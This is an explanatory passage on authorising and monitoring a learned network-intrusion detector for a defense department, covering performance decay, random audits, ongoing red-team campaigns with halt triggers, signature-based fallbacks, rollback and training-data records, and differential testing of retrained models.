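The date from which an approval period is counted matters as much as its length. Suppose developers freeze a model in January, testing takes six months, authorisation takes another three, and the official then grants a one-year approval. The model will be 21 months old when the approval ends. If it initially detected 99% of campaigns and its detection rate fell by 1% of its current value each month, it would by then detect about 80%. With a shelf life of nine and a half months, it would provide only about two weeks of acceptable service after authorisation.

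The department should use the detector while still testing it. It can issue an interim authorisation to test, and a six-month trial on the live network produces alerts from the first day. Analysts could act on these alerts while the red team continues its campaigns and the signature-based tools remain in place. The detector would be useful before its full approval, though nobody could yet rely on it to catch a stated share of intruders.

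Random audits are good at exposing false alarms, doubtful labels and forgotten exclusions, but they are much less likely to expose hidden intruders. If intruders are active on ten of the network's 20,000 machines, and experts thoroughly search 50 random machines each month, they have only about a 26% chance of finding any of the compromised machines in a year. Searching important or suspicious machines would probably find more. Random searches should still continue, because focused searches depend on someone's idea of where an intruder would be.

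Running six red-team campaigns a month would cost about as much over a year as a single test of 76 campaigns, and the evidence would stay recent. The approval could require an investigation, and a halt to any automatic blocking, whenever the detector misses two or more campaigns in a month. If its detection rate had fallen to 70%, the detector would have a 58% chance of triggering a halt in the first month and an 82% chance within two. If it still caught 95% of campaigns, it would have a 3% chance of triggering an unnecessary halt each month, or about one chance in three over a year. That risk seems acceptable if a halt only returns decisions to analysts, but it would be too high if a halt switched the detector off.

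A signature-based fallback provides some protection when the learned detector fails, although it does little against new attacks, as the Navy's malware tests showed. Suppose the learned detector catches 95% of campaigns and the fallback catches 50%. If campaigns arrive evenly through the year, the network can rely on the fallback alone for just under six weeks before the yearly detection rate drops below 90%. The approval should therefore limit how long the fallback may run alone and require someone to tell the commander when it takes over.

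Defenders can also return to an earlier version of the model, but that version may be past its shelf life. It may also contain the same weakness if an adversary poisoned the training data months ago. Defenders therefore need records of each version's training data.

The department has begun to require similar records in software development. Under an instruction in force since September 2026, software teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Approval records for a detector could go further and link each test result to the exact model, threshold and list of muted alerts that produced it. Staff could then see at once which results a change had made out of date.

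The Department of Defense manual mentions differential testing, which suits retraining well. Testers give the same input to two similar programs and investigate where the outputs differ. A retrained detector could run silently beside the old one for two weeks on live traffic. If the two disagreed on 300 flows a day, analysts could review a random 100 of them in about eight hours. The review would show whether the new model had stopped detecting attacks that the old one caught, or had begun to flag a harmless program. It would not reveal attacks that both models missed, so testers should also run fresh red-team campaigns against the new model before it replaces the old one.
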